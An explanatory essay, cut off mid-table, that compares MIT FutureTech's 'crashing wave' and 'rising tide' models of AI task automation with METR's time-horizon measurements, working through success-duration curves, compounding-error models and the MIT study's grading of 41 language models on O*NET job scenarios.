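# Crashing Waves and Rising Tides: Two Models of How AI Automates Work Tasks

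## The two models and the curve that tells them apart

As AI systems improve, they succeed at more of the tasks that people do for pay. This could happen in two ways. In one, AI goes from failure to success on a narrow group of tasks, and later on another group, while the rest of human work stays much as it was. In the other, AI gets somewhat better at nearly all tasks together. Workers would get much less warning under the first pattern, because someone could find an AI tool useless for years and then, within a short time, as good as a colleague. Under the second, almost everyone would have a mediocre tool that improves a little each year.

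*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research group MIT FutureTech, names two patterns in how AI capability improves. In a **crashing wave**, capability jumps abruptly on a narrow set of tasks while changing little on others. In a **rising tide**, it improves gradually on many tasks at the same time. The group had experienced workers grade the answers of 41 language models to thousands of job tasks, and concluded that the rising tide is the main pattern.

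Murray, in *How will AI automation hit*, quotes lead author Matthias Mertens, who explains the difference by describing people on a beach. A wave suddenly knocks a few of them over, whereas a tide rises around everyone. In a November article, *We lead MIT’s FutureTech program on the economics of AI*, Thompson (2026) and his colleague Damian Saccocio again describe AI as improving steadily and across most tasks at once.

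Mertens and colleagues present wave and tide as two ends of a continuum, so a set of tasks can lie anywhere between them. To place it, they look at how quickly AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer. They expect waves if success collapses beyond a certain length, and a tide if it barely depends on length.

### Tasks and how long they take

Both models describe the automation of tasks, and a job is made up of multiple tasks. If a wave automated one of them, the worker would still have the others, so even very abrupt automation of tasks need not eliminate a job.

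Researchers who want a list of tasks usually start from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. Its *Task Statements* file lists 18,838 tasks and links each to exactly one occupation. A task is labeled "core" if it scores at least 67% on relevance to the occupation and at least 3.0 on average importance, and "supplemental" otherwise. The statements are short and general, such as "Assign duties to workers, and schedule shifts" and "Prepare checks that itemize and total meal costs and sales taxes".

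Nobody can grade an answer to a statement that general, so the MIT group used task instances, concrete and self-contained work scenarios that each represent one task in the database. In the scenario for restaurant checks, the payment system has just gone down and a table of five wants three separate bills, with one tax rate on food, another on alcohol, and appetizers at half price before six o'clock.

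The study measures a task's size by its duration, the time a human worker would need to do it. The restaurant bills take five minutes. Preparing a status presentation on a delayed software project, for a committee of the customer's executives, takes about four hours. Designing a nine-month leadership programme for hourly staff at a manufacturing firm takes a week. The median task duration across the model answers was 2.75 hours. A tenth of the answers were to tasks of half an hour or less, and a tenth were to tasks of 25 hours or more.

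Duration is the time a person would need for a task, and the AI usually needs much less. It applies to one connected piece of work. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, the nonprofit that made task duration a standard measure for AI, gives the example of a thousand one-hour mathematics problems. METR counts these as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could work on them in parallel. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

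### The success-duration equation

A model's success rate on tasks of about the same duration is the share of its answers that meet some quality bar. In the MIT study, the bar is a score of at least 7 out of 9, meaning the answer is usable without edits. Measuring the success rate for shorter and longer tasks gives the success-duration curve. It normally slopes downward, since a longer task offers more chances to go wrong.

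A straight line describes such a curve badly over a wide range, because it eventually predicts success rates above 100% or below zero. Statisticians avoid this by using log-odds. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 75% success rate means odds of 3 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A 50% success rate has log-odds of 0, a 90% rate 2.20, and a 10% rate −2.20. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, and equal steps in log-odds are not equal steps in percentage points. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a 50% success rate to 73%, but a 90% rate only to 96%.

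Mertens and colleagues assume that log-odds fall in a straight line as the logarithm of task duration rises:

P(success) = Λ(α + β · log₁₀ T)

Here T is the task duration, and the expression in brackets is the log-odds of success. The logistic function, Λ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), turns log-odds into a probability. The constant α sets the height of the curve. The slope β is the change in log-odds when tasks become ten times longer. The curve is flat when β is near zero and falls more steeply as β becomes more negative.

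With all 41 models pooled and T in minutes, the paper's estimates are α = 1.02 and β = −0.27. For a 15-minute task, log₁₀ T is 1.18, so the log-odds are 1.02 − 0.27 × 1.18 = 0.70 and the predicted success rate is 67%. The predicted rate falls to 61% at 150 minutes and 54% at 1,500 minutes (25 hours), a drop of only 13 percentage points for a task a hundred times longer.

### Why a steep slope makes a wave

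An artificially steep curve shows the mechanism best. Suppose the slope is −4 and a model succeeds on half of all 150-minute tasks. It then succeeds on 98% of 15-minute tasks and 2% of 1,500-minute tasks. Now suppose a better model handles tasks ten times longer equally well, which shifts the whole curve one power of ten to the right. Success rises from 50% to 98% on 150-minute tasks and from 2% to 50% on 1,500-minute tasks. It hardly changes on 15-minute tasks, where it was already nearly perfect, and rises from near zero to only 2% on 15,000-minute tasks. All the visible progress is on tasks near the tipping point, and people who do that work see AI go from failing to succeeding within one or two generations of models.

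With a flat curve the same rightward move does much less to any one task, and does about the same to all of them.

Mertens and colleagues contrast their slope with the one from METR's study of software tasks, which they report as −1.08. The table below starts with the MIT curve and a second curve with METR's slope, both passing through 61% at 150 minutes. It then moves each curve one power of ten to the right.

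| Task duration | Slope −0.27 | Same curve, moved tenfold | Slope −1.08 | Same curve, moved tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 67% | 73% | 82% | 93% |
| 150 minutes | 61% | 67% | 61% | 82% |
| 1,500 minutes | 54% | 61% | 34% | 61% |

On the flat curve, every task gains 6 or 7 points. On the steeper one, the gains range from 11 points for the short task to 26 for the long one. This difference is real and fits the metaphor, but the steeper curve is still far from the artificial case above. For a worker with 25-hour tasks, AI's success rate would rise from a third to three-fifths, which few people would call a crashing wave.

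The slope also affects a model's time horizon, a popular summary measure. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the METR study, defines this as the task duration at which a model succeeds at a given rate, usually 50%. The steeper curve in the table crosses 50% at a little over six hours, and the flatter one at about 100 hours. Two models that do equally well on 150-minute tasks can thus have time horizons that differ by a factor of 16 only because one curve is flatter.

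### Narrow and sudden are different properties

In the wave metaphor, AI affects few tasks quickly, while in the tide metaphor it affects many tasks slowly. But the number of tasks affected and the speed can vary independently. Mertens and colleagues allow for this when they write that a tide could "still be quite disruptive if it happens quickly".

Breadth, the range of task lengths in transition at once, depends only on the slope. Here, tasks of a given length count as in transition while AI's success rate on them is between 10% and 90%, or between −2.20 and 2.20 in log-odds, a distance of 4.39. Log-odds change by |β| for each tenfold change in duration, so the tasks in transition at any moment span 4.39 / |β| powers of ten. For the artificial slope of −4, that is 1.1 powers of ten, such as from 40 minutes to a little over eight hours. For −1.08 it is about 4.1, such as from one minute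 to roughly 195 hours. For the MIT curve's slope of −0.27 it is more than 16, such as from one minute to tens of billions of years, so every paid task is in transition at once.

Individual models in METR's data have steeper curves than −1.08. Kwa and colleagues found that a model's 80% horizon is four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon, which gives a slope of about −2. The band of tasks in transition is then 2.2 powers of ten wide, for example from 10 minutes to 26 hours. This is much narrower than the MIT band, but it still extends to tasks that take most of a normal working week.

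Speed needs a second ingredient, the growth of the horizon over time. The link takes only a few lines of algebra. Let H be the 50% horizon. At T = H the log-odds are zero, so α must equal |β| · log₁₀ H, and the equation for any task becomes

log-odds = |β| · (log₁₀ H − log₁₀ T)

This is also how Kwa and colleagues write their curve. Now follow one task for a year. Its duration T stays the same. If the slope stays the same too, the only thing that moves is H, and the yearly gain in log-odds, δ, is

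δ = |β| · g

where g is the yearly growth of the horizon in powers of ten (g = 1 means that the horizon grows tenfold in a year). A task that climbs from 10% success to 90% has to gain 4.39 in log-odds. At a steady pace this takes

4.39 / δ years, or 4.39 / (|β| · g) years.

Assuming a constant slope looks reasonable for the MIT data. When Mertens and colleagues let the slope vary with the model's release date, they found no statistically significant change.

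The estimates in *Crashing Waves and Rising Tides* also provide a check on the formula. For frontier models, meaning the best-performing models of each period, the paper estimates a slope of −0.31 and a δ of 0.41 a year. Dividing δ by the size of the slope gives g = 1.33. The horizon then grows about 22-fold a year and doubles every 2.7 months, which matches the doubling time the paper reports. Yet at that δ, the success rate on a task takes almost 11 years to rise from 10% to 90%. Even around 50%, where growth is fastest, it rises by only about ten percentage points a year.

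In METR's data, the horizon grew more slowly than in MIT's, but success rates on individual tasks rose faster. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled every 207 days between 2019 and 2025, so g was about 0.53, less than half the MIT figure. The slope of −2 gives a δ of 1.06, so a task makes the same climb in about four years.

The next table gives the number of years from 10% to 90% success for other combinations.

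| Slope | Horizon doubles every 207 days | Horizon grows tenfold a year | Horizon doubles every 2.7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.31 | 27 | 14 | 11 |
| −1.08 | 7.7 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| −2 | 4.1 | 2.2 | 1.6 |

So a flat curve means gradual change only if the horizon grows slowly enough. At a slope of −0.31, each task would complete its transition in about four years if the horizon doubled every 32 days, as quickly as it does at a slope of −2 under METR's 2019–2025 trend. The change would still be spread across many tasks, like a rising tide, but it would be fast.

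The formula also shows why a short doubling time can be a poor guide to the pace of automation. If the curve is almost flat, raising it slightly moves the point where it crosses 50% far to the right. Mertens and colleagues say this applies to their own result, and that in the extreme case a model that automates virtually nothing new would still show an extremely short doubling time. They therefore prefer to measure progress by the yearly change in success rates.

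The curve is an average over many tasks of the same length, so it does not show how a model performs on each one. A 50% success rate could mean that a model gets every task right half the time, or that it always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the others. Thompson makes the same observation about the two-thirds success rate of the best models in the MIT study. When METR looked at repeated attempts, the results fell between these two cases. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

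If tasks of equal length differ a lot in difficulty, each can go from failure to success quite fast, at its own date, while the group's average success rate rises slowly. The figure of 4.39 / δ years then holds for the group, and a typical task in it changes faster. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) raises a closely related problem about METR's curves, which some analysts use to infer how an agent's risk of failure changes as it works through a task. A curve fitted across different tasks cannot separate that change from differences among the tasks, but repeated runs on the same task can.

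### What could make a curve flat

Mertens and colleagues offer one possible explanation for the slope, though they stress that their estimates do not depend on it. In this account, a task contains a chain of critical steps, each of which relies on the one before, and the number of steps is proportional to task duration T raised to some power γ. The number of steps a model can complete before its first fatal mistake varies between attempts, and σ measures the spread on a logarithmic scale. The model succeeds if it completes every step before making such a mistake. If the variation follows a logistic distribution, the account gives exactly the success-duration equation, with a slope of β = −γ/σ.

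Two facts about work could therefore flatten the curve. One is a small γ, which means that long tasks are hardly more sequential than short ones. A week-long project might consist mostly of separable pieces, and a model that can do the pieces can do most of the project. The other is a large σ, which means that success depends heavily on factors largely unrelated to length, such as whether the model knows the subject.

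A large σ and a small γ both make tasks of all lengths improve together, but only a large σ slows the improvement. If better models multiply the number of steps they can typically sustain by 10^ρ each year, the yearly gain in log-odds is δ = ρ/σ, so a larger σ makes every task change more slowly. Because δ doesn't depend on γ, each task improves as fast with a small γ as it would on a steep curve.

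Mertens and colleagues write that the same amount of AI progress automates work more gradually when the curve is flat. In their model, this is true if "the same amount" means the same growth in the horizon, or if the curve is flat because σ is large, but it is false if the models' staying power grows at the same rate and the curve is flat only because long tasks are loosely coupled.

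## The case for crashing waves

The term "crashing wave" comes from Mertens and colleagues at MIT, who apply it to what they call a prominent view, that a language model's success falls exponentially with the number of dependent steps in a task. They cite a 2023 debate that included the AI researcher Yann LeCun. They also cite *Faith and Fate* (2023), in which Nouha Dziri and colleagues examined how well transformers, the neural networks behind language models, handle problems with many parts. The main evidence for the pattern comes from METR, which writes about time horizons rather than crashing waves and built its measurements to track and forecast AI capabilities, largely for safety reasons. Explaining how automation reaches workers requires combining METR's data with the older argument about errors in multi-step tasks.

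### How errors compound

Suppose a task has n steps, each depending on the one before, and an AI system has the same small chance ε of making a fatal mistake at every step. It completes the task with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1%, the system completes 37% of 100-step tasks but fewer than 1% of 500-step tasks, even though the steps of the longer tasks are no harder.

If each hour of human work contains the same number of steps, a model that succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks succeeds on 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of ten-hour tasks. On hundred-hour tasks, it succeeds 0.9¹⁰⁰ of the time, or about once in 38,000 tasks.

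If a new model makes fatal mistakes a tenth as often, its success rate on one-hour tasks rises from 90% to 99%, which few users would notice. On ten-hour tasks it rises from 35% to 90%, and on hundred-hour tasks from almost zero to 35%. The new model almost always fails at thousand-hour tasks, as the old one did at hundred-hour tasks. At any moment, the tasks with success rates between 90% and 10% span only a factor of 22 in length, for example from one hour to 22 hours. This crashing wave follows from assuming only that mistakes are fatal and equally likely throughout the work.

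Both assumptions are open to challenge. People often fix their mistakes, and AI agents (models that work through a task by using tools) increasingly do so too. Kwa and colleagues read through failed runs in METR's data and found that GPT-4 had got stuck repeating a failed action in 12 of 31 cases, compared with 2 of 32 for o1, a later OpenAI model. The formula still works if ε counts only the mistakes that the system never repairs. But it is then less obvious that ε is constant, because the system's ability to notice a mistake may depend on what has already happened in the run.

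Some evidence suggests that a model's errors can make further errors more likely. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers gave models the knowledge and the plan for a long task, so that only execution could go wrong. In models that answered without reasoning first, earlier errors raised the error rate on later steps. For such models, success rates would fall even faster than the simple formula predicts. Qwen3 stayed relatively accurate up to its hundredth turn when it reasoned before answering. Errors therefore don't have to compound, and a method that suppresses compounding could move the tipping point a long way at once.

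### Half-lives

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) tested the simple formula on METR's data and found that a constant failure rate for each minute a task would take a human could explain how agents' success fell on longer research-engineering tasks. Under this formula, each agent has a half-life, like a radioactive isotope, and that half-life equals METR's 50% time horizon (6.6 hours in the example above).

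Forethought's online version of *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* notes the odd consequence that an agent that has completed ten hours' worth of work without failing is no more likely to fail in the next hour than it was in the first. The essay gives one possible reason, which is that a task may consist of a series of steps, and failing any one of them can end the attempt.

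The half-life model assumes a constant failure rate, so it predicts that an agent's 50% horizon is 3.1 times as long as its 80% horizon. The 2025 METR paper found that it was four to six times as long, so the measured curves were somewhat flatter than the model predicts.

Ord later changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who allowed the failure rate to change during a task. Hamilton used the Weibull model, a standard tool for survival data, in which

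P(success) = exp(−C · T^κ)

Here C is a constant that sets how quickly success falls off. When κ is 1, the failure rate is constant. When κ is below 1, the rate drops as the task goes on, and Ord now thinks this is the usual case. In that case, agents do better than his original model predicted on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

The table below shows how much this matters by comparing three curves that all cross 50% at 6.6 hours. The middle curve uses κ = 0.7, which makes the 80% horizon about five times shorter than the 50% horizon. The last is a logistic curve of the kind METR fits, with a slope of −2.

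| Task duration | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 83% | 84% |
| 10 hours | 35% | 39% | 41% |
| 100 hours | 0.003% | 1% | 9% |

For tasks of up to ten hours, the curves are so close that it would take a lot of data to tell them apart. For tasks of around a hundred hours, where the evidence is thinnest, one model predicts that the AI never succeeds and another predicts that it succeeds about once in twelve attempts.

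A falling failure rate doesn't refute the compounding argument either. If a suite mixes easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, agents fail the hard ones early. The surviving attempts are then mostly on easy tasks, so the average failure rate falls even though the rate for each task stays the same. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* identified this ambiguity, which means that errors could be compounding at a steady rate within every task in METR's suite.

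The gap between the two horizons has become less certain. In March, METR (2026) disclosed that its software had mistakenly included a penalty term when fitting the curves. Such penalties usually pull a slope toward zero and make a curve look too flat. *The Ineliminable Anchor* quotes figures that METR reported the same month for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025: about 55 minutes at 50% and 20 minutes at 80%. The first is 2.75 times the second, which implies a slope of about −3.2. Rounded figures for one model are weak evidence, but they are closer to Ord's original position than to his revised one.

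*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an independent reanalysis, gives evidence against crashing waves. It argues that METR's horizons describe a task of typical difficulty for its length, but that real tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty, and the hard ones lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it. On that analysis, METR's 80% horizons are too long by an order of magnitude. If so, as tasks get longer, the average success rate across all tasks falls more gradually than the success rate on a typical task.

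### The chain of steps in MIT's model

The formula that Mertens and colleagues give for the slope, −γ/σ, comes from a more general form of the same idea. The number of critical steps, N, grows with the task's duration T:

N = N₀ · T^γ

N₀ is the number of steps in a task of unit length. When γ is 1, a task that takes ten times as long has ten times as many critical steps. When γ is 0.5, it has about three times as many, and when γ is 1.5, about 32 times as many.

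Let B be the number of steps a model survives before its first fatal error. Its logarithm is a typical value η plus a random term:

log₁₀ B = η + ε, where ε follows a logistic distribution with spread σ

(This ε is the random term in MIT's notation, not the error rate above. MIT's full version also lets the typical value differ between fields of work.) The attempt succeeds if B is at least as large as N. Taking logarithms of both, this happens when η + ε is at least log₁₀ N₀ + γ · log₁₀ T. Because ε is logistic, the probability is

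P(success) = Λ((η − log₁₀ N₀)/σ − (γ/σ) · log₁₀ T)

This is the success-duration equation, with a slope of −γ/σ. A better model has a higher η, which raises the whole curve in log-odds without changing its slope.

If the spread σ is 0.5, a model's luckiest tenth of attempts get at least 157 times further than its unluckiest tenth. With γ at 1, this spread gives a slope of −2. With a smaller spread, a model nearly always breaks down after about the same number of steps, so the curve drops almost vertically.

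The constant failure rate serves as a benchmark. When every step carries the same independent risk, chance alone produces a fixed amount of variation, a factor of 22 between those same two points. That corresponds to a σ of about 0.3 and, with γ at 1, a slope of about −3.3. A steeper curve would require long tasks to be disproportionately entangled, or errors to cause further errors, as in the experiments on models that did not reason. Any source of variation besides chance makes σ larger and the curve flatter.

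The case for crashing waves assumes that long tasks are long chains of dependent steps, and that AI fails mostly through accumulated errors rather than gaps in its knowledge. This is quite plausible for software projects, since one fatal bug stops a program from running, however good the rest of it is. METR's definition of a long task also favors a high γ, because it excludes separable work.

### METR's measurements

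Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks from three sources. Sixty-six were single actions that take a software developer one to 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four files. Another 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take from one minute to 30 hours. The remaining seven were eight-hour machine-learning research problems from a benchmark called RE-Bench. Among the 170 tasks, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes a person nine minutes, and rewriting a financial backtesting program to run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

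To find these durations, METR paid skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks. It collected more than 800 timed attempts totaling 2,529 hours. A task's duration is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. For 21 tasks without human timings, METR's researchers estimated the duration.

The AI agents then tried each task about eight times. Software scored every attempt, and METR converted the scores to success or failure, using human performance as the threshold for tasks that allowed partial credit. METR fitted a curve relating each agent's success to task duration and used it to find the agent's 50% horizon.

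The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. It doubled about every 207 days over that period (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days). The 80% horizon, which measures more reliable performance, was shorter but grew about as fast, doubling every 204 days.

Kwa and colleagues also found that models tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73. We would expect this if each new model could do the tasks just beyond the previous model's limit. They also rated the longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on less messy ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both, with no sign of a plateau on the messier tasks.

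The fit has weak points. Success drops abruptly between tasks that take under a minute and tasks that take longer, but the two groups come from different collections. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) applied a more flexible method to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, letting the data determine how human time converts into difficulty for AI. Difficulty barely rose between two and 30 minutes, and outside that range it rose almost linearly with the logarithm of time. It therefore rose much less from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases in time.

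This result is mixed for the wave view. Over the nearly flat stretch, task length barely predicts whether AI will succeed. But tasks of equal difficulty become feasible together, so a model that could do the tasks at the start of the stretch would soon be able to do much of the work along it. People with two-minute tasks and people with half-hour tasks would feel the change at about the same time.

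All of this concerns software and research. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time-horizon measure to other benchmarks, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen, using a method that can work from coarser data. METR describes similar exponential trends at very different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. This supports the part of the wave model in which AI automates different kinds of work at different times. The comparison provides little evidence about steepness because, as Mertens and colleagues point out, it did not report the shape of the success curve for each benchmark.

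### Horizons in 2026

In January, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on an enlarged suite of 228 tasks. The table gives some of the results, which predate the March correction.

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
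| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |

On these figures, the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. The old suite gave 165 days for the same period. The new estimate for the period since 2024 was 89 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, which changed the trend a little.

Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes that she predicted in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March considered her forecasts much too conservative. She also warns against taking the 12 hours literally. The 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model failed too few of the tasks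 to locate its limit.

Long tasks are expensive to build and even more expensive to time. The January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had human timings for only five of them. In May, METR added a warning to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5, then a new Anthropic model, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR judged that the model was roughly on trend and probably still could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

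The doubling time has held up better than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated both while treating the human timings as uncertain. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's speeds would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis could not test whether METR's harder tasks attracted stronger professionals. If they did, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and the trend itself could be wrong.

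METR's most recent update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on November 20. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds far longer and more open-ended tasks and finds that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse on work that required judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments.

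Compounding error explains why success should fall steeply as tasks get longer, but not why progress should be confined to certain kinds of work. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, offers an explanation. Newsroom America reports that it has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and that it is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm. If that remains so, capability will surge in a field once developers learn to score its work automatically, and progress elsewhere will be slower.

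### A worker just beyond the horizon

Suppose a software engineer's typical assignment takes 40 hours, and the best model's horizon starts at 12 hours and doubles every 131 days. The table shows projections for the engineer's assignments, and for a 1,000-hour project for comparison, under a logistic curve with a slope of −2 and under a constant failure rate.

| Date | 40 hours, slope −2 | 40 hours, constant failure rate | 1,000 hours, slope −2 | 1,000 hours, constant failure rate |
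|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year ago | 6% | near 0% | under 1% | near 0% |
| Today | 26% | 10% | 2% | near 0% |
| In one year | 65% | 72% | 10% | under 1% |
| In two years | 91% | 95% | 38% | 30% |

A year ago, the engineer could have tried AI on a whole assignment, watched it fail, and reasonably concluded that it was no threat. Today it still fails most of the time, but a year from now it will succeed on about two-thirds of assignments or more. Someone whose tasks take a quarter of an hour went through this change earlier and now sees almost no further improvement, while people running 1,000-hour projects have barely noticed anything yet. Going from near-total failure to near-total success in three years is slower than the metaphor suggests, but three years is short compared with the time needed to train for a different career.

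The engineer may also misjudge whether a task falls within the horizon. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes someone new to the project, who doesn't know its history. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took five to 18 times longer than the code's maintainers on some of METR's own programming tasks, and that the AI agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times. An assignment that takes an experienced employee four hours could therefore count as 20 to 72 hours on METR's scale. An employee who reads about a 12-hour horizon and finds that AI can't do a four-hour job might dismiss the measurements as hype, when the job is in fact beyond the horizon.

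The same thing would happen in other fields on different dates. If a field's horizon is a hundred times shorter than software's and grows at the same rate, it reaches any given level about 2.4 years later. The delay could be much longer for work that depends on judgment, since the growth rate may be lower. In either case, a worker can get warning by trying AI on shorter pieces of the same kind of work. The AI that fails at least three quarters of the engineer's 40-hour assignments already succeeds at half of the 12-hour ones.

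## How MIT tested 41 language models on everyday work tasks

METR's steep curves come from software and research tasks, most of which a computer can score. Mertens and colleagues wanted to know whether success also falls steeply in ordinary jobs, where people often have to judge how good an answer is. They needed tasks from across the economy and people who knew the work well enough to grade the answers. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that also supports AI safety research, funded the study together with a technology company that the paper does not name.

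The restaurant checks are a good task to follow through the study, because anyone can verify the answer.

### From a job description to a scenario

The group began with version 29.2 of O*NET, which has 18,786 tasks, slightly fewer than the current list. Many are mainly physical, so the researchers used GPT-4 to screen the list. They asked it to estimate how much time the most powerful language model could save an average worker without lowering the quality of the work. GPT-4 could allow for improvements likely within the next 12 to 24 months. It sorted the tasks into five bands. The lowest was for savings of 10% or less, with surgery and hands-on equipment repair as examples. GPT-4 put 11,768 tasks (62.6%) above that band, including the restaurant checks.

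A saving of 10% is a low threshold; *GPTs are GPTs* (2024), an earlier study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues of which tasks AI could affect, used 50%. With the lower threshold, the MIT group included many tasks that are only partly text. The prompt's example for the band just above the cutoff was a scientific experiment in which the model helps to document the protocol. Nobody timed workers with and without AI, so the screen also relies on one language model's guess about what language models can do.

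GPT-5 then wrote six scenarios for each task, with a limit of about 150 words per scenario. Each scenario had to describe a realistic situation at the level of an experienced worker, and someone had to be able to answer it well in no more than three pages. Scenarios for manual and vocational jobs had to use plain language. The scenario with the three restaurant bills was one of the results.

GPT-5 also filtered the scenarios, using three tests:

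- **Text only.** A model can draft an invitation, but it can't send one, so a scenario that required sending it would fail.
- **Self-contained.** The scenario had to include any information that a model could not be expected to know or look up.
- **Representative.** The scenario had to cover a meaningful part of the original task. If a home health aide's task is to help clients eat, bathe and dress, a written procedure for helping them eat covers less than 10% of it, according to an example in the prompt.

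When a scenario failed, GPT-5 wrote another, for up to ten rounds. The group dropped 232 tasks because it could not get enough valid scenarios for them. That left 11,536 tasks and 69,216 scenarios.

This procedure produces much tidier problems than most people face at work. A real waiter has to remember who ordered the salmon and whether the manager waived the charge for the nachos, while the scenario supplies these details in writing. GPT-5 was also one of the models that later answered the scenarios, and problems that pass a language model's check for clarity and completeness may suit language models unusually well. Workers later confirmed that the scenarios were realistic, but a realistic scenario can still leave out the hard part of a job.

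### The models

The 41 models came out between June 2023 and August 2025. Twenty-one are proprietary and 20 are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them. They range from GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro down to a version of Google's Gemma 3 with about a billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-5 counts twice, once with its "thinking" mode and once without.

This variety lets the group compare old models with new ones and small models with large ones. But an average over all 41 doesn't describe any model that an employer would choose today. The sample includes Llama 2, from 2023, and no models from the 11 months before the July revision. The separate estimates for frontier models are a better guide to the best available AI, though they also end with models from August 2025.

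Every model ran on its default settings and got the same instructions, which named an occupation and a task and asked for a clear, well-structured answer of no more than 700 words. The researchers did not tune the prompt for any model, so a skilled user might have got better answers. They set the word limit to lighten the work of the graders, who had five answers to read. But 700 words is only about a page and a half, and GPT-5 wrote the scenarios for answers about twice that long. The limit is plenty for the three restaurant bills, but it allows little more than an outline of the leadership programme, which would take a person a week. This may be one reason why the measured slope is so flat.

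### The workers and the scale

The group recruited its graders through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, starting on September 22, 2025. Participants had to live in the United States, have an approval rating of at least 75% on the site, and have worked in the occupation for at least six months. The last rule excluded 13.7% of the people who tried to take part. Six months gives a waiter plenty of practice preparing checks, but it may not qualify someone to judge a leadership programme.

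Participants chose a task from a list for their occupation and read one scenario. If they did not confirm that they understood it and that it was realistic and representative of the task, they got a different one. They then read answers from five of the 41 models and scored each from 1 to 9. The researchers did not tell them that AI had written the answers, although anyone who uses chatbots may well have guessed. At the end, participants said whether they had enough information to judge, and the researchers dropped the data of those who did not.

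The same person also estimated how long the task would take a human, usually after reading the five answers. These estimates are noisier than the timings METR used for most of its tasks, and noise in durations tends to flatten a curve.

Participants scored each answer by how a hypothetical manager would see it. Scores of 1 to 3 mean the answer is not useful, and a 1 means someone would have to start from scratch. Answers that score 4 to 6 help but need editing. Answers that score 7 or higher are usable as they are. A 7 meets the minimum requirements, an 8 matches the work of an average worker, and a 9 exceeds it.

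Since the bar for success is a 7, an answer with a single error that takes a minute to fix counts as a failure, just like a useless one. That makes sense for a study of automation, since someone still has to find the error, but the success rate therefore understates how much AI can help a worker who checks its output.

Mertens and colleagues repeat their analysis with the passing score raised from 7 to 8 and then to 9. Across all models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, 49.7% scored at least 8, and 27% scored the maximum of 9. Only about 10% scored exactly 7, so a slightly stricter standard for "usable" would not change the results much. Requiring better-than-average work, a score of 9, would cut the success rate by more than half.

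Scores of 8 and 9 depend on what the grader imagines an average colleague would produce, because the study had no human answers to compare with the models'. Mertens and colleagues name *GDPval* (2025), by Tejal Patwardhan and colleagues, as the closest comparison to their own work. It compared AI output with work by people, but for only 44 occupations. The MIT group could cover thousands of tasks because it didn't collect human answers. As a result, nobody knows what share of human answers would have scored a 7 under the same conditions, though it would surely be below 100%.

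### Good and bad answers

In the restaurant scenario, two of the three bills split a $12 calamari that is half price, so each should include $3 for it. In the paper's example of a bad answer, the model charged $6 on each bill, which adds up to the full price. Everything else was right, including the different tax rates on food and alcohol, the free nachos and the $15 gift card.

| Bill | Good answer | Bad answer |
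|---|---|---|
| A: burger, pasta, two cocktails, half the calamari | $59.84 | $63.08 |
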